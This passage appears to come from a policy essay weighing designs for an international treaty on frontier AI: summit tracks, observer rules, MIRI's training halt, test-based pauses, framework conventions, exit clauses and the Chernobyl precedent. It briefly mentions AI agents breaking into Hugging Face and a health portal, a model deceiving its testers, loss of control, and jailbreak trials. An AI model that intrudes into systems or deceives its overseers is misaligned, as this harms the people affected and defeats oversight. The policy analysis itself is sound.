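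No voting rule has made a great power accept limits it did not want. Voting can still be useful in AI talks, because it stops a few reluctant countries from blocking a text the others want to write. Years later, new leaders in the United States or China might see the danger differently and join, as China and France eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A small core, linked institutions or a network

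Some proposals for AI would use both a small group and a large one. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, suggested splitting the international AI summits into two tracks. One would deal with the safety and governance of advanced AI. Countries would qualify for it by criteria such as their AI capabilities, concentration of expert talent or authority over leading developers, and the main AI companies would also take part. The other track would include many more countries and discuss how AI could serve the public. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits to follow up on promises.

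Velasco and colleagues had some evidence that small meetings that included companies could produce results. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers from several countries, including China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. The Paris summit of February 2025 covered many more subjects, including jobs and culture, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. A narrower agenda might not have persuaded the Trump administration to sign, but Britain did complain that the declaration contained too little about security.

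The plan was designed for summits that issue voluntary declarations, and it would give the smaller track a great deal of power. This core group would choose the hosts, set the agenda on advanced AI and run the committee that helps decide who attends the wider track. Countries outside the core group might tolerate this at a summit, but they would have more reason to object if it were writing a treaty for them to enforce. Negotiators could reduce the problem by copying the talks of 1967 and 1968. The core group would write the first draft, and the wider track would then have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to propose amendments that the core group had to answer. The core group could reject them, but it would need the other countries' votes to adopt the text at the UN.

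The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions and no central authority. A "regime complex" is a collection of bodies with different members and tasks, like those that deal with climate change. For AI, separate bodies might handle scientific assessment, common standards, benefit sharing and security threats. Some would include every state, and others only countries with the relevant technology or similar aims. Governments could start where they agreed, and a deadlock over military AI would not hold up work on testing.

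The paper from Carnegie, an American think tank, also sets out the drawbacks. Without coordination, institutions may duplicate some work and neglect the rest. Countries can also take a question to whichever body suits them or set up a rival one, and the United States and China are especially likely to do so. The paper treats international rules for cyberspace as a warning of how fragmented the result can be. For frontier AI, the main danger is that the United States and China would stay out of the body with authority over training limits and join only bodies without it.

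*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to a call for frontier AI controls, led by Finland and Norway, that had signatories from more than 30 countries by October. Komaitis supports mandatory testing but is wary of a new global institution. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and nobody could coordinate the response. Governments, companies and universities then set up response teams in many places instead of handing internet security to one authority, and from 1990 the teams shared information through a common forum. AI institutes could work the same way, so that a test in London would be comparable with one in Nairobi and each country would have experts who understood local uses.

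This would be a good way to build skills that a treaty needs anyway, and it could begin without American consent. It would do much less to restrain a developer. Networks follow common internet standards because a computer that ignores them cannot communicate with the others, whereas a developer that ignored a limit on training would gain an advantage. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Internet governance was also less decentralized than it looks, since the US government supervised the central address system until 2016.

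Technical standards give some governments influence long before a treaty does. According to Stokel-Walker, the ITU adopted a standard for comparing the performance of large AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading work on a testing system based on it. If a treaty later required developers to pass "internationally recognised" tests, Chinese engineers might already have written many of them. American and European governments that want a say in those tests would have to send people to the standards meetings now.

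### Observers, companies and the people who would live with the rules

Observers at treaty talks usually cannot vote, but depending on the rules, they may be allowed to sit in the room, see drafts, speak or suggest wording. At CCW meetings they include states that have not joined, international organisations and campaign groups. In January 2026 the chair of the expert group held a separate online session to take these observers through changes to the text (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

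States can also use such rules against their opponents. In November, Russia wanted CCW observers to speak only at the end of each day, in a "non-politicised manner", and the session to stop if any member complained. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the main target was the EU, an observer that had often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions a "prospective veto" over observers' statements, and even the United States objected. Two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda, and the dispute continued into the main conference. An AI conference should settle its observer rules before it begins and let a majority decide procedural disputes.

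Companies tend to get better access than campaigners. The UN's new commission on AI has more than 40 members, and none comes from civil society or a university. Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's safety online, argued that groups that work with vulnerable people are often the first to hear about harm. Governments have a practical reason to listen to these groups as well as to companies, because the groups may report harm that companies have not noticed.

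The International Labour Organization goes further than observer status by giving employers and workers votes. Since 1919 each member country has sent four delegates: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes separately, and adopting a labour treaty takes two thirds of the votes cast. Governments then decide whether to ratify it. AI talks could similarly give votes to developers and the public, but it is not obvious who would speak for the public. Workers have unions that elect their leaders, whereas most groups that campaign on AI have only donors and supporters.

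Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI in the magazine *Noema* in September 2026. Organisers choose members of such assemblies by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group matches the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. They do not have to seek re-election, own no shares in the industry, and have more time to study the question than most voters.

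National assemblies have had mixed results. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. A global assembly of 100 people met online in 2021 to discuss climate change and presented its conclusions at the UN talks in Glasgow, but it had no formal part in the negotiations.

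One objection is that 1,000 people are too few to represent the world. If organisers drew them in proportion to population, about 180 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 40 American, and the chance of including anyone from Barbados would be about one in 30. A sample that size could estimate informed opinion on a yes-or-no question to within about three percentage points. But treaties are agreements between states, and American senators would feel little pressure from an assembly that was 96% foreign.

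Selecting members and letting them speak freely would also be difficult in countries where people cannot safely criticise their government. Chinese members might repeat the official position, but if organisers left China out, its government could dismiss the result. Whoever picked the experts would also have a lot of influence, because most members would start with little knowledge of AI and specialists disagree about how dangerous it is.

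These objections are strong reasons not to give an assembly power over a treaty, but weaker reasons not to ask its advice. An assembly would be poorly suited to setting a compute threshold, but it could usefully consider how much delay in new medicines people would accept for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe, since experts have no special authority on that question. The best time to ask would be before governments agreed on a mandate, when the answer could still affect what they negotiated. Governments could also require the conference's chair to reply in writing to each recommendation before delegates voted on the text.

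## Should strict limits come first or be added later?

A mandate for AI talks would also have to settle how much the first treaty should require. Researchers and campaigners have published drafts and outlines that differ widely on this. Some would halt frontier training as soon as the treaty took effect. Others would halt it only if tests found a danger, and still others would set up institutions first and negotiate limits later.

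The proposed thresholds also vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that begin restricting training at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. One draft, by Tolga Bilge, reserves training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and bans it above 2.5 × 10^25.

### A halt from the first day

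The most detailed strict draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. Members would promise not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the working rules limit things that inspectors can count or check:

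- No training run may exceed 10^24 operations, and no further training of an existing model may exceed 10^23.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list.
- Within 120 days, members must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.
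- Members must ban research that would make general AI more capable or help cheats evade verification. Narrow work, such as drug discovery, may continue.

The limits on training and chips support each other. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but not the training ban. The research ban is meant to stop better methods from making small clusters dangerous.

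Some developers had already trained models with more computation than the ceiling allows. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly to leave a margin for better training methods, but researchers now estimate that these methods improve sixfold each year, so a year of progress has probably used up that margin.

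Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any state, member or not, seemed close to building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression, but that promise would not bind a non-member, which might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that an explicit rule deters better and is harder to abuse. The precedent is weak because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

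Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to delay strict limits. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Chips also keep spreading, and governments may start to build secret data centres. The point about running models has probably become stronger since 2025, because companies now use powerful unreleased models in their own research. The draft concentrates on training, so a treaty signed in 2027 might need controls that the draft lacks.

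The obvious objection to starting with strict limits is that nobody would sign. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the strictest draft, accept that the political will does not exist, and they sketch a gradual route to the same treaty. The United States and China would start with a mild step, a joint declaration. They would then report confidentially each year on their most important systems and give advance notice of large training runs, and only after that negotiate the ban. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

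Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that if a private company built superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. That is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does little to reassure people who doubt it is coming and would be under surveillance anyway.

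The inspection rule has a more practical flaw. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so its two initial members, the United States and China, could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The two countries could still monitor each other by satellite and other intelligence methods, and either could leave the treaty if the other refused inspections too often.

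### A pause that depends on tests

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder text, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to let an institute examine it during training, including its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure work on the model paused. Scholefield and colleagues would like the treaty to cover military models too, and they think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

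This design could appeal to governments that disagree about the danger. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign believing the pause will never come, while one that fears AI can expect it fairly soon. But both would have to trust whoever runs the tests. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the United States would have to accept a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

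The wording also doesn't settle what happens when an institute is unsure. Institutes should be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but governments have to enforce a pause only if the institutes determine that it does pose one. With today's tests, an institute may often be unable to show either. The treaty could be almost as strict as MIRI's if doubt leads to a pause, but it may hardly restrict anyone if work can continue until someone proves the danger.

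Proving that a model is dangerous can be slow. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't prove that it could help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether the model helps novices make one. Such a trial could take months, during which the developer might finish its next model.

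Scholefield and colleagues would also let institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one accident that damages a reactor's core in every 10,000 years of its operation. Governments could write a similar number into an AI treaty, but developers have no reliable way to calculate whether they meet it.

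### Limits in later protocols

Villalobos and Maas (2024) recommend a framework convention in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise their case, separate treaties on different AI issues could fragment international law. One broad convention could cover safety, research, standards and the sharing of benefits. Its duties could be firm where governments agree and the science is fairly clear, and looser elsewhere.

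Villalobos and Maas would still have the first text list the protocols to come, with a timetable for negotiating each. It would also create an institution and specify how it would verify and carry out what members agreed. It helps to do this early because if inspectors already have a right of access, later talks only need to settle what they should look for. Governments may also grant that access more easily before they know whose models it will affect.

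A framework convention can also lead to strict limits. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) lists nine possible protocols. They would allow only an international laboratory to develop systems above a certain level of risk, and would bar everyone from developing systems above a higher level until adequate safeguards existed.

| Design | What it asks | Of whom | When limits begin |
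|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A cap on training, declared chips and research bans | All members, while outsiders lose access to chips | When the treaty takes effect, with 120 days to declare chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Developers above a compute threshold, and the states that host them | Audits from the start, a pause only after a finding |
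| Villalobos and Maas | An institution, verification rules and a timetable for protocols | All members, with some duties firmer than others | As each protocol takes effect |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Up to nine protocols, with limits based on risk | All members, with the riskiest work reserved for a joint laboratory | As each protocol takes effect |

The main objection to framework conventions is that the protocols may come late or never. The ozone convention's protocol followed in two and a half years, but others have taken longer. The climate convention of 1992 had no binding targets for cutting emissions until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005 without the United States. The tobacco convention dates from 2003, and its first protocol, on smuggling, took effect in 2018. A mild convention may also delay strict limits by letting governments claim that they have dealt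 with the problem.

Supporters of adding limits later can rightly reply that a strict treaty nobody signs restrains nobody, and that some institutions are better than none. But a timetable alone gives little assurance, since the negotiators of the pandemic agreement have already missed one deadline for their annex. A stronger approach is to put a limit in the first text with a starting date, and let it take effect unless members vote to stop it, as the ozone treaty did with its 50% cut. A reluctant government might still refuse to sign, but a future limit that it has a chance to prevent is easier to accept than an immediate halt.

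### How would a limit end?

A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will want to know how it could get out of a strict treaty. MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a multi-year record of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and there are strong controls on misuse, which they say could take decades. But these conditions appear in their commentary, not in the draft's articles on revision and duration. In practice, the limits would last until the United States and China both agreed to relax them.

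The withdrawal clause would do little to reassure anyone who fears a permanent ban. A member could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines. After leaving, it would still risk attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied this problem in July 2026. Finke found no earlier treaty, from the limits on warships in 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, that named an achievement that would bring it to an end. They had expiry dates or withdrawal clauses, or simply continued. An AI treaty could try to do better, but each possible condition has drawbacks:

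- A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may be just as dangerous when it arrives.
- A period without serious AI accidents is measurable, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. Accidents may also be rare only because the limits are working.
- A panel of experts could judge the danger better than a calendar, but governments may not want to hand it the decision.
- A technical test could be clear and still mislead. In one trial, no tester extracted harmful answers to all ten test requests in 3,000 hours of attempts. When the challenge was open to everyone, several people managed it within five days.
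- A joint global AI project would end the race, but if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing.

Finke recommends a five-year cap on training. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Finke would thus impose limits at once and decide later how to end them, whereas the ozone convention put off limits until governments knew more.

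Under MIRI's draft, the more cautious of the two powers can keep the limits in place, whereas under Finke's plan the less cautious one can refuse to agree on conditions and wait for the cap to expire. Finke's treaty is therefore much easier to sign for a government that fears a permanent ban, but less reassuring for one that fears catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough.

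Finke would also shorten the notice period for withdrawal to four months, about as long as the fastest large data centre took to build. Members could then respond before an outsider overtook them. But a member that had prepared in secret could begin a huge training run four months after announcing its withdrawal. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, so wide membership would make a firmer treaty possible.

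### Treaty time and AI time

Any plan to add limits later depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would manage tasks of nearly seven working weeks by late 2027 and more than a year's work by late 2028.

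| Agreement | From the start of talks to an adopted text | In force | Growth in AI task length over the same time, at METR's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | 4 months, 1986 | 1986 | 2 times |
| Landmine ban | 11 months, 1996–97 | 1999 | 9 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 25 months, 2022–24 | Not yet | 130 times |
| Montreal Protocol, counted from the ozone convention | 30 months, 1985–87 | 1989 | 300 times |
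| Pandemic Agreement | 41 months, 2021–25 | Not yet | 3,000 times |

The larger figures illustrate the mismatch in speed and are not forecasts, since no one can expect the trend to hold that long. The length of the tasks an AI can complete is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. But a treaty's text can become outdated well before it takes effect. The Council of Europe's committee, for example, began its work about eight months before ChatGPT came out.

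Drafting a treaty need not take years. Much of the time shown in the table passed before governments wanted an agreement. Once the nuclear powers wanted a partial test ban in 1963, they finished the treaty in under two weeks.

METR's figures weaken the case for a slow framework convention, because a protocol that followed two and a half years later would have to cover very different systems. But they do not necessarily favour starting with a halt. If governments could agree on reporting and testing in one year but would need three to agree on a halt, the milder treaty would start two years earlier, and AI could change a hundredfold in that time. It is better to begin with the milder treaty unless doing so would delay the halt.

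### Five months after Chernobyl

The fastest treaty in the table followed the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986, when a reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told nobody abroad until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May the board of the IAEA decided to convene experts to draft international agreements. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in Vienna on 21 July. By 15 August they had agreed by consensus on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of accidents and one on helping after them.

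Governments adopted both conventions at a special session that ended on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, so it took effect on 27 October (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). A state could also apply it provisionally before being legally bound.

When the experts began their work, the IAEA already had both Cold War blocs as members. In 1983 and 1984 it had drawn up guidelines on emergency help and on exchanging information after a radioactive release, according to an editorial note in *International Legal Materials* (1986), an American law journal that reprinted both conventions. The published record of the talks also includes working drafts of the agreements.

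The convention also required very little. If an accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border, the country responsible must immediately tell the states at risk what happened, where and when, and then supply details such as the likely cause, the weather and the expected release. Every member names a contact point that is always available. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons was voluntary, though all five nuclear powers said they would do it. The convention did not close any reactors or set any safety standards. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies mainly on members reviewing one another's reports.

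Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that governments can agree quickly on reporting accidents, but little evidence of how quickly they would accept strict limits. An AI notification convention could probably meet Guterres's one-year deadline. The 1986 text would also help the United States and China define their own incident channel. They could list the kinds of system it covers, require a report whenever an incident might harm another country, and agree on what the first message must contain. An AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital's computers would clearly require a report, but a developer's discovery that an unreleased model had deceived its testers would be harder to classify, because no harm had yet crossed a border.

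### Waiting for a crisis, or drafting before one

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. They think the United States and China put national advantage first and that better summits will not change this. They think a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system might change it, by making the consequences of inaction too serious to accept.

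Not every crisis leads to lasting rules. The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks, whereas COVID-19 killed millions and produced little lasting cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis is more likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, people trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. In the case of COVID-19, the origin was disputed, the World Health Organization was weak, and governments blamed one another.

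This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few cases whose outcomes were already known. Chernobyl does not fit it perfectly, because the United States took part even though the fallout harmed it far less than the Soviet Union and Europe. Equal harm may matter less when a treaty requires little.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a small test of the argument. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal, governments have issued statements and companies have made voluntary commitments, but no talks on binding rules for frontier AI have begun. The harm was limited and one American company was responsible, so Wilkinson and colleagues would probably not have expected more.

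The strongest objection to relying on a crisis is that the first one large enough to change minds might be too large to recover from. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop development before a dangerous system exists. A crisis could also speed up the race, for example if Washington blamed a Chinese model for an attack and decided it needed a stronger one of its own. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis instead of waiting passively. Governments would write "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance, with a fixed core of duties, separate parts that suit different kinds of crisis, and existing bodies ready to enforce them. They would also agree beforehand on red lines that would trigger particular responses.

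Their example is the Kigali amendment to the ozone treaty. Governments had proposed versions of it since 2009, so a full draft was ready when they agreed in 2016. The example supports drafting early more than it supports waiting for a crisis, since no disaster prompted the amendment. The amendment also depended on a treaty that already had members, expert panels and a fund. A strict AI protocol would be much easier to adopt in an emergency if a mild convention had already set up the same things for AI.

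Lawyers could draft much of such a protocol now and leave the compute threshold blank until governments needed it. The draft could include rights for inspectors, voting rules, a low number of ratifications needed for entry into force, provisional application and an expiry date like Finke's. Legislatures could prepare the domestic laws to go with it. Governments could also draft a notification convention, which they would not need a crisis to adopt.

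However, inspectors would need information that a treaty text can't provide. MIRI's draft allows 120 days for declaring chips, which is longer than the 3.6 months it now takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. If governments began registering chips before a crisis, inspectors could start verifying a halt on the day it took effect.
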